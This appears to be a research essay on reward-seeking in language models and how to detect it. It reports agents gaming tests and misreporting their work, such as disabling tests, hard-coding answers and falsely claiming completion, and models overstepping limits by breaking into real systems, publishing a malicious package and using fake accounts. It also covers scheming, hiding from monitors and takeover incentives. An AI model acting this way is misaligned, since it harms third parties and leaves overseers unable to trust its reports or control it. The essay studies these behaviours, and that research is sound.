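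Greenblatt describes faults that nostalgebraist interprets as reflexes, because they continue even though Greenblatt plainly doesn't want them. Some of the details suggest more flexibility than that, because the agent adapted its response to each obstacle. When a reviewing model pointed out unfinished work, the agent cited time limits that didn't exist, but it gave way much more readily when a human merely hinted that something was missing. When Greenblatt added a check that let the agent stop only after printing a statement that the work was complete, it sometimes printed the statement falsely.

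Greenblatt's explanation is closer to nostalgebraist's than their contrasting experiences suggest. Greenblatt thinks the models seek to appear successful, but that much of this behavior comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than from one coherent idea of apparent success.

Another reader argued that slightly more varied training would probably make reflexes more sophisticated and more sensitive to useful facts about the situation. With enough such training, it might be hard to say when a collection of reflexes had become a pursuit.

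### Do models behave differently when a task looks graded?

Models pursue scores flexibly in some contexts but not others. To explain this, nostalgebraist proposes that they have learned a separate way of behaving for contexts that look like graded episodes. People do something similar when they study an examiner's habits at school but don't look for a hidden marking scheme at work.

Models should find it easy to tell training tasks from ordinary use, because a self-contained task with a clear measure of success looks quite unlike a message from someone in the middle of a project. This difference may last, because designers of training tasks want the model to understand what success means and have no reason to disguise the tasks. Designers of tests that imitate real use, by contrast, try to hide that they are tests and can keep improving the disguise.

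The direct evidence is informal. When nostalgebraist gives a Claude model a score to raise, it tends to find solutions that improve the score without achieving the intended goal. The score often comes from a language model applying a rubric, so nostalgebraist has also tried showing Claude the rubric as a description of what is wanted, without any scores. The results came much closer to the intended goal, though they were perhaps slightly worse by the grading model's standard.

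Removing the score in that comparison makes the task look less like a graded episode, but it also removes the feedback that lets a model discover the judge's mistakes by trial and error. Even a model that treated both tasks alike would probably exploit the judge less without that feedback.

*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) examines a more controlled case, in which a user repeatedly presses a coding agent to raise a visible score. The score comes from a file in the agent's workspace that also contains the correct labels. In a preliminary classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. So a visible score and some pressure can be enough to lead a model to exploit the labels, even in a conversation with a user. But the user had asked for a higher score, so the models may have followed the request too literally instead of treating the conversation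 as a graded episode.

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study of metagaming in o3, disagreed with much of nostalgebraist's account. Schoen thought it gave too much weight to personal experience, since other people see reward hacking in everyday coding fairly regularly. Schoen added that nobody claims models cheat all the time, so it isn't surprising that they often don't. Schoen also cited the experiments with contrastive beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants.

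In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that models adapt to what they think the grader wants, and said that how often people see cheating probably depends on how they use the models. Schoen thought this claim was far weaker than the one the original post seemed to make. They still disagree about whether models' faults in everyday use have the same cause as their score-chasing in tests.

They also disagreed about why Sol has become so good at software design. Design is hard to check automatically, so nostalgebraist took the improvement as a sign that skills learned in graded training carry over to other tasks more than the habit of cheating does. Schoen replied that developers probably train design skills directly, using language models to grade the work against rubrics written by other models. If so, the skill didn't have to carry over very far, and ordinary design work is more like some graded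 training than it seems.

A model could behave well in ungraded settings and still have a general drive to satisfy graders, because that drive would give it no reason to chase scores when it believed no grader was present.

### Other explanations for the difference

Graded training tasks are often long, and no human takes part. One reader suggested that the length and the lack of a human matter more than the grading. The reader sometimes writes several hundred test cases, tells an agent to keep working until they all pass, and comes back hours later to a report of success. In a typical case, the agent has disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded answers for 10 others. The reader sees little misbehavior when supervising closely.

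Greenblatt's observations also support this explanation. Cheating seemed to become more likely as agents put more work into a task, and Opus 4.6 tended to stop early and oversell its work only after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. But a loop that runs until every test passes also closely resembles a graded episode, so we can't use these cases to tell the two explanations apart.

Task difficulty may also matter. Many everyday tasks are easy for current models, so cheating would gain them little even if someone were grading. Another reader, who had watched Claude Sonnet 5 struggle for hours to repair a disk, proposed that models cheat only as a last resort because they risk being caught. This fits how developers choose training tasks at the edge of a model's ability. It also fits the earlier example with lax and strict graders, where knowing the grader helped less the more often honest work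 succeeded.

Another possibility is that ordinary helpfulness also comes from reinforcement learning, but with graders that are harder to guess. Developers may start episodes in the middle of realistic coding sessions and score them on many criteria at once. If a model can't tell what such a grader will overlook, it does best by doing what the user seems to want. A single drive to score well could then explain both cheating on predictable tests and honest work under less predictable grading, without the model needing a separate way of behaving when it isn't graded. This is the least reassuring of the explanations, because the honest work might not last once the model got better at guessing what those graders reward.

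Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that developers might correct the damage by following training with automatic checkers with a stage in which human experts compare complete attempts at hard tasks. The earlier training would make the model able to produce good attempts, and the experts could reject those that involved trickery, including trickery they found in the record of tool use. Byrnes was speculating, and he later partly withdrew the suggestion, saying that his comment should have been about approval from language models instead of human preferences.

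### Four training signals and four kinds of failure

Byrnes then developed the idea into a broader scheme, also in August 2026, which links each of four training signals to a characteristic failure.

| Training signal | Typical failure | Byrnes's main example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Human vices, such as spite and jealousy | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
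| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checkers | Ruthless literalism, like a genie that grants the exact wording of a wish | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Approval from a language model | Trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Greenblatt's observations |

The last two rows differ in what the grader understands. A test suite accepts anything that passes, however far it is from what the developers meant. A language model can follow the general intention behind an instruction, so Byrnes doesn't expect training with language models as judges to produce ruthless literalism. But these judges make mistakes, especially on complicated work, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. This matches Greenblatt's report that overselling is worst on tasks that are hard to check, and that misleading write-ups often fooled the models reviewing them.

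Developers now use both kinds of grader heavily, so Byrnes expects a model to work out which kind of training a situation resembles and behave like the genie in one case and the trickster in the other. This refines nostalgebraist's hypothesis, because a context could look graded in more than one way.

The scheme fits either a general drive to satisfy graders or a set of separate habits. A model that wanted to satisfy any grader would flatter a person, take a test suite literally and mislead a confused judge. But a model could also learn each of these behaviors separately, from the signal that rewarded it. Byrnes describes the behavior and sets aside the motives behind it. The vices in the first row are different because they come from imitation training, which gives no score and so can't directly reward an interest in graders.

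Real training also mixes the signals. Byrnes points out that a model trained only to imitate a ruthless optimizer's outputs can become ruthless too. If developers merge specialists by distillation, the student could behave like the genie without ever facing a checker. Another reader noted that human raters and language models often score against similar rubrics, so flattery and trickery might be the same strategy aimed at different judges. Byrnes agreed that they overlap but expects the most effective strategies to differ somewhat.

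### What happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident and examines the first three in detail.

In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

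Claude Mythos 5 found that one of the target's simulated users would regularly install a Python package that didn't exist yet, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, trying many email providers and looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

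The other three incidents began differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into neighboring systems and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

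Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that the internet was simulated. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

The evidence of bias is strong for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, they classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the system as real in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11 to 88 percent,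 but the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

All four incidents happened in tests with an obvious measure of success, which fits the hypothesis about graded contexts. But grading may not be the cause, because the models were also told to attack something, worked for hours without a human, and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use because users there aren't telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

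Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

The same difficulty arises with a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the model and had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because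 of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

### Would a drive to satisfy a grader explain the incidents better?

Such a drive would explain the models' persistence, and their pursuit was certainly flexible. Mythos 5 kept changing its methods until it found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. But finding the flag was both the assigned task and what a grader would check, so a model trying to complete the task would have had the same reason to keep going as one trying to score well. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

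One of the replays comes closer to separating the two. Anthropic told the internal research model that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid justification. When replayed from around the point where its target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. A model trying to avoid a low score might well do this, but the instruction also gave the model permission to stop and a way to do so, and either of those might have been enough.

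Another result fits neither account well. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when the last message in its context reminded it to stay within the scope of its task, but in only 40 percent when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Neither the task nor the likely grader changed in those three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions create a kind of momentum, which may also have biased its reading of new evidence.

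Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some reinforcement learning episodes but did not become more common during training, whereas o3's reasoning about graders did. Adding more alignment environments reduced the bias. This is weak evidence that reward for high scores did not produce the bias, but it does not explain where the recklessness came from.

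A strong drive to finish the assigned task, along with biased reasoning and momentum, therefore explains Anthropic's incidents without any special interest in graders. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for such an interest. The Claude models attacked systems they treated as part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's model tried to get the answers to the test, which would raise its score without showing that it could do the work.

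## What would a general drive predict, and how could it be detected?

A model that breaks into a server to get the answers to a test probably cares about its score in some way. But several different goals could lead it to do this, and they would lead to different behavior in other situations, so a test for a general drive has to start by defining these goals exactly.

### Four goals that fit the same training

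- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score on the current episode and values it for its own sake. The term comes from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the quantity that training uses to reinforce the action it is taking now. Alex Mallen defines this goal in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.
- A deployment-influence seeker, also Mallen's term, wants its current way of thinking to still control the model when developers put it to work. It will give up reward if that helps.
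- A seeker of reward beyond the episode wants high scores over a longer span, such as all future attempts by copies with the same weights. Carlsmith classes such a model as a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later.

A model driven to satisfy whatever grader is present most closely resembles Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker. Mallen expects real models to have blurred mixtures of such goals, perhaps alongside ordinary helpfulness.

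In basic reinforcement learning, the quantity that reinforces an action at step *t* is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. Language models usually receive a single score at the end of an episode. If γ = 1 and an episode of three actions scores 0.8, each action has a return of 0.8. A return-on-the-action seeker then makes the same choices as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, so training can't favor one over the other.

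An agent that seeks the return on each action differs from one that seeks only the final score when training judges separate actions by separate standards. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer gives a bonus that counts only toward the action it approves. At the first step, the agent can document its plan, which earns a bonus of 0.3 and leads to a final score of 0.6, or skip the documentation, which earns no bonus and leads to a final score of 0.8. The return on the first action is 0.9 for documenting and 0.8 for skipping, so an agent that seeks that return documents its plan, while one that seeks only the final score skips the documentation.

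Mallen suggests that developers could use such bonuses to produce return-on-the-action seekers on purpose, since an agent could hardly take over the world in one action. Training can also separate an action's return from the episode's reward by accident. As a small example, Xiaomi withholds credit from the tokens of a faulty tool call, so those tokens no longer share the episode's reward.

### What the drive predicts

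A model with a general drive to score well should adapt quickly to an unfamiliar grader, because it would only need to learn what the new grader rewards. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen expects that a little training would redirect such a model, and that a description of the new scoring rule in the prompt might be enough if the model treated it as true. A model that had instead learned a set of exploits would need practice on the new grader, unless one of its existing exploits happened to work.

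The model should also look for information about scoring when it is uncertain, as long as the search lowers its expected reward by less than the information raises it. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of a lax grader, knowing the grader raised expected reward by 0.08, so the search is worthwhile if it lowers reward by less than that. Ignoring a readable scoring file next to its work is therefore better evidence that a model lacks the drive than declining a long search under a length penalty.

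If a model has a general drive to satisfy graders, it should follow the grader when the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, as the late o3 checkpoint often did on coding style and honesty. It should also take control of its score when that is easy and the benefit comes before the episode ends.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gave two small models this kind of control by having them grade their own answers. When Llama-3.1-8B's own grade served as the reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both reward and quality ended near 0.20. But the training reinforced high grades for 500 rounds, which could produce inflated grades even if the model had no prior drive for reward. To test for an existing drive, researchers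 would give a trained model control of its grade for the first time and observe what it did, with no further training.

Such a test would also need a baseline, because the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average even when the self-grades had no effect on reward.

The last prediction, which Mallen argues for, is that one copy of a model would readily report another's cheating if reporting raised its own score. A point earned in one episode does not benefit a copy working on another, so reward-on-the-episode seekers have no common stockpile to build or defend. Agents that all wanted the same lasting thing, such as control of a permanent reward channel, would have a reason to cover for each other. Selfish copies could still cooperate if someone promised to reward them all later, and anyone who had gained control of the scores could easily provide that reward.

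### What happens when no grader is in view?

Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, the approval a reward-seeker was tracking is undefined. Training doesn't determine how the model behaves in that case, because it only compared scored attempts. Two policies could behave identically in every scored episode and differently elsewhere, and no update would have favored one over the other.

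If no grader is present, such a model might act as though one were, or it might fall back on other motives, such as helping the user. Carlsmith raises the possibility of a model that cares what a hypothetical evaluator would think of its work, even if nobody will run the evaluation. Mallen adds that a capable model might reflect on what it wants and reach an unpredictable answer.

Part of the difference is in how the model handles a small chance of being graded. Suppose a shortcut would add 0.3 to the model's score if a grader is present, but the model cares enough about the user to count the shortcut as a loss of 0.05. A model that weighs reward by its probability takes the shortcut only if it thinks the chance of grading is above 0.05 / 0.3, or about 17 percent. A model that always assumes it is in training takes the shortcut even when the chance is one in a thousand.

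Mallen gives a reason to expect the second kind. If a model relaxes whenever it thinks nobody is scoring it, it will sometimes relax by mistake during training and lose reward. But this pressure against relaxing may be weak if training never contains situations that look as clearly ungraded as real use. Good behavior in ordinary conversations is therefore evidence against a drive that always assumes grading, but very weak evidence against one that depends on how likely grading seems.

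### Observations that separate the explanations

The table compares a general drive with four alternatives. "Graded contexts only" means a policy that pursues scores when a task resembles its training tasks and otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant. Each entry describes a pure case.

| Observation | General drive, limited to the episode | Toolkit of exploits | Graded contexts only | Intended instruction-following | Classic wireheading |
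|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of grader, described in the prompt | Adapts at once | Tries familiar tricks | Adapts if the task looks graded | Uses the description as a clue to what the user wants | Looks for a way to control the reward |
| Scoring is unclear but cheap to investigate | Investigates | Checks only familiar places | Investigates if the task looks graded | Clarifies the request | Investigates what sets its reward |
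| The grader and the user disagree on a harmless matter of style | Follows the grader | No consistent side | Follows the grader if the task looks graded | Follows the user | Follows the grader until it can control the reward |
| An ordinary-looking chat that the model believes a grader will score | Follows the grader | Behaves as in any chat | Behaves as in any chat | Follows the user | Follows the grader until it can control the reward |
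| A believable offer to set this episode's score | Accepts | Accepts only if it resembles a known trick | Accepts if the offer looks like a graded task | Declines unless the user wants it | Accepts and tries to keep control |
| A chance to lose points now for more points in later episodes | Declines | No consistent choice | Declines | Does what the user asked | Accepts |

A chat that looks ordinary can distinguish a general drive from a habit triggered by how a task looks. Researchers could test this by finetuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy would learn that a rubric judge scores everyday conversations and that its taste differs from the users', and the other would learn that nobody scores them. Schoen doubts that models strictly distinguish graded environments from others, and says they seem to reason about likely graders more generally.

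Reading the model's reasoning would help less. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

### Honest tests

The most direct test for a general drive is to offer the model what that drive would make it want. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, distinguishes honest tests, which really do let the model profit from misbehaving, from traps, which trick it into thinking it can misbehave safely. An honest test might let the model change every part of the process that scores the episode. In Mallen's version, developers give the model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container and tell it the truth about the arrangement.

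A reward-on-the-episode seeker that is given the chance to set its own reward to the maximum should take it, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to deploy it. A deployment-influence seeker should refuse because accepting would expose it, and a model that follows its instructions as intended should also refuse. Accepting is therefore evidence that a model seeks reward on the episode, but refusing doesn't show whether it is well-behaved or hiding a desire to influence deployment.

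Refusal may also mean that the model doesn't believe the offer. Suppose honest work would earn a reward of 0.6, and taking control would earn 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if the developers interrupt and penalize the model. Even a pure reward-seeker should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 60 percent likely to be genuine. If developers train against whatever the test reveals, they penalize the model for accepting, which makes the offer partly false, and later versions may learn to distrust similar offers.

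The late o3 checkpoint, which sometimes dismissed a warning of human review as a bluff, shows how serious this problem could be. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers said that nearly any interaction led the model to reason at length about the environment's real purpose, with several layers of guesses about what the testers wanted it to think. The researcher doubted that honest tests could distinguish such a model's possible motives.

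AI systems have good reason to distrust what humans tell them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans control much of what these systems see and believe. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. A company would publicly commit to making no deliberately false statements between two special markers, called honesty tags. It would train models to recognize the tags, block users from typing them, and have a compliance officer review every use each quarter. The draft makes exceptions for pretraining text that discusses the tags and for some models that have learned not to trust the tags.

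This policy would restrict some of the other methods. Experiments with contrastive documents work by giving models false beliefs, and a model that knows developers do this has more reason to doubt a genuine offer. Forethought's draft would still allow such experiments but would forbid deceptive offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy.

No one appears to have published a full honest test. *Making deals with AIs* describes a related test, in which models could report their own misalignment for a cash bounty from a $100 prize pool. Money may appeal to a model with long-term plans, but a model that seeks only reward on the current episode would have little reason to claim the bounty, because it would not raise that episode's score.

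### Graders the model has never met

Researchers can also withhold a whole family of graders from training, different in kind from the ones used, and then see how the model treats them. For example, they could evaluate a model trained on software tests with an essay judge or a simulated customer who rates a service. Each of these graders would need a weakness that honest work doesn't exploit.

The exploit experiments suggest two precautions. One is to test each model with and without a request to look for weaknesses, as EleutherAI did, because two equally skilled models differed greatly in how often they cheated unprompted. The other is to keep every test family out of training, which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* did not do in its combined condition.

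That study also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of exploitation could recognize another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors for flattery and for padded answers scored 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's cases. Detectors scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from cheating on code. If one drive caused all three, we might expect the detectors to transfer better. But the same drive could leave quite different traces in a flattering reply and a rigged program, so this is weak evidence for separate habits.

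Mallen proposes a related check on the same graders, in which developers would keep some of their best oversight out of training and use it only for evaluation. If the training graders rate a model's work highly and the withheld ones don't, the model has learned to exploit the difference, although several motives could explain why.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

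In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In the confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20 percent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as unclear instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

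OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both its main answers and its confessions. The main answers increasingly fooled the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge.

A general drive limited to the episode predicts this result. The answer and the confession have separate rewards, so by Mallen's definition they are separate episodes, even though they appear in one transcript. A model with this drive can cheat for the first reward and confess for the second without contradiction. A learned habit of reporting mistakes would also produce accurate confessions. So would intended honesty, though it fits less well with the cheating.

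Confessions are more informative about goals that extend beyond the episode. A model that wanted its copies to keep using an exploit that earns high reward would have a reason to hide it, because developers might fix the weakness. Frequent admissions are therefore some evidence against such a goal. The evidence would be stronger if researchers first showed that the model understood what developers do with confessions. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited compute and data.

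### An experiment that varies only the graders

None of these tests shows whether a variety of graders creates the drive. An experiment could test this with a single pool of programming tasks, each asking for a program and a short explanation. Sixteen kinds of grader could score the same submission, including hidden tests, a speed measurement, a style checker, a judge of the explanation and a judge that compares two submissions. Each grader would have its own weakness, which would appear in one task in five and be worth the same number of points as the others.

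The researchers would train models with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 kinds of grader, keeping the tasks, number of attempts and amount of compute the same. They would vary which graders appear in the smaller sets, so that one weakness that is unusually easy to exploit couldn't produce the result. Running each condition three times from each of two starting models would take 30 runs. Following Meinke's earlier proposal, one starting model would be unmodified and the other would be finetuned to think about reward more often.

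With a fixed budget of 16,000 attempts, a model trained with one kind of grader gets all 16,000 on that kind, while a model trained with 16 kinds gets only 1,000 on each. A second set of runs should therefore hold the number of attempts per kind constant and let the total vary. A third set should use 16 kinds of grader with no weaknesses, to show the effect of variety when the model gains nothing from knowing the grader.

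After training the models, the researchers would test each one with four unfamiliar kinds of grader. They would record how often the model looked for scoring information and how often it exploited a weakness after looking. They would also measure its grader gap on matters unrelated to programming and its honest ability on tasks with sound graders.

If variety produces a general drive, models trained with more kinds of grader should investigate unfamiliar graders more often and show larger grader gaps. If it produces a toolkit, they should have more exploits for the graders they trained with but change little elsewhere. If only the honest scores rise, variety has mainly made the models more competent. Meinke's toy model suggests that the drive could appear abruptly, so a flat result would rule out the drive only for the range tested.

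*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the team that measured the grader gap, suggests improvements to the measurement. One is to test it on models trained to seek reward to different, known degrees. For instance, researchers could train five models to side with the grader in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of example conflicts, then check whether the measured gap ranks them in the right order.

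The post also proposes changing how much power a model believes the grader has over its future. A model that values approval for its own sake should follow a grader it believes is powerless as readily as one it believes is powerful, while a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal should follow only the latter.

However, trying to change a model's beliefs can teach it something unintended. When the team taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too high on a benchmark, the model sometimes concluded that they had already erased them and deliberately did badly to act consistently with that belief. Researchers therefore need to check what a model learned from the documents before they interpret its behavior.

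### Why the length of an episode matters

A reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to start a plan whose benefits come after its episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, no AI could seize control of its reward process until at least six months from now. A model with shorter episodes would gain nothing by working toward a takeover, and might report other AIs that were doing so if reporting them earned it reward.

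The relevant episode may be longer than the one developers have in mind. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, such as one conversation, from the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training pressures the model to optimize. One test of the incentivized episode's length is a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, training should produce agents that take the point.

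Carlsmith reports that simple agents trained with policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, learn to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which continually updates an estimate of each action's value, gave the points away almost 90 percent of the time. Selection between models can also lengthen the span. If developers had 1,000 agents play 100 games each and kept the one that did best in the last game, an agent could benefit from sacrificing earlier games.

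The risk that a model interferes with its grader also depends on what the model believes about its episode. Mallen contrasts a broad assignment to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with a narrow one to make a single part of training more efficient on a small budget. A model that treats the broad assignment as one long episode has more time and more reason to interfere with whoever will judge it. Smaller assignments reduce that risk but make it harder for agents to work together.

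A model can do serious harm even in a short episode, because it can damage a system in minutes if that raises its score. Short episodes also don't guarantee that its goal will stay short-sighted. Mallen worries that a single copy might adopt a long-term goal during use and spread it to other copies through shared notes or code.

### Does training against visible reward-seeking hide it?

If developers catch a model seeking reward and train it until they no longer see this behavior, the model may have changed its goal, or it may have learned which situations are tests. Mallen argues that repeated selection like this favors deployment-influence seekers and schemers, since they have a reason to look well behaved. Developers in a race would have to deploy a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

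One experiment shows part of this process in a model's behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat at in three ways, with a monitor that detected only one. When they penalized the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped using the detectable method but cheated in another way about 26 percent of the time. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. The penalty left another rewarded method in place, so the model didn't need a hidden motive to keep cheating.

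In an invented example, 60 of 100 candidate models are visible reward-seekers, 2 are hidden ones and 38 behave as intended. If a test catches 57 of the visible seekers and neither of the hidden ones, 43 models remain, and five of them are seekers. The share of seekers falls from 62 percent to about 12 percent, but the hidden ones go from 2 of 62 seekers to 2 of 5.

If developers retrain the 57 instead of discarding them, and a tenth learn to hide while the rest change their goal, there will be about 8 hidden seekers instead of 2. The total number of seekers still falls from 62 to about 11. The outcome depends mostly on how many retrained models hide instead of changing, and nobody has measured that for a frontier model.

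There are reasons to expect the number to be small. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans and chances of escape, which could lower its training score. Mallen adds that a model might lose forms of reasoning it never needs in training. A model whose goal covers only the current episode also has no reason to resist retraining that would change that goal.

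Ward and colleagues also tried a technique that doesn't change the reward. When the monitor flags an attempt, training on that attempt updates only a separate, removable set of weights, which the developers delete after training. In the arithmetic puzzles, this brought all three kinds of cheating close to zero. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, detecting some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the undetected forms too. However, in those tasks the researchers also penalized flagged attempts by the version of the model without the removable weights.

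Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to exploit its grader during training, might also help. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and might speed it up where the model hadn't noticed any conflict.

The released o3 is consistent with both views. One reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought o3's safety training had reduced the behavior mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably hadn't trained on that test. One of the researchers replied that the released model still cheated in real use and behaved better partly because it recognized alignment tests. The researcher also worried that developers might adjust their training methods until visible signs disappeared from evaluations, which would select against those signs even if the developers never trained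 on the evaluations themselves.
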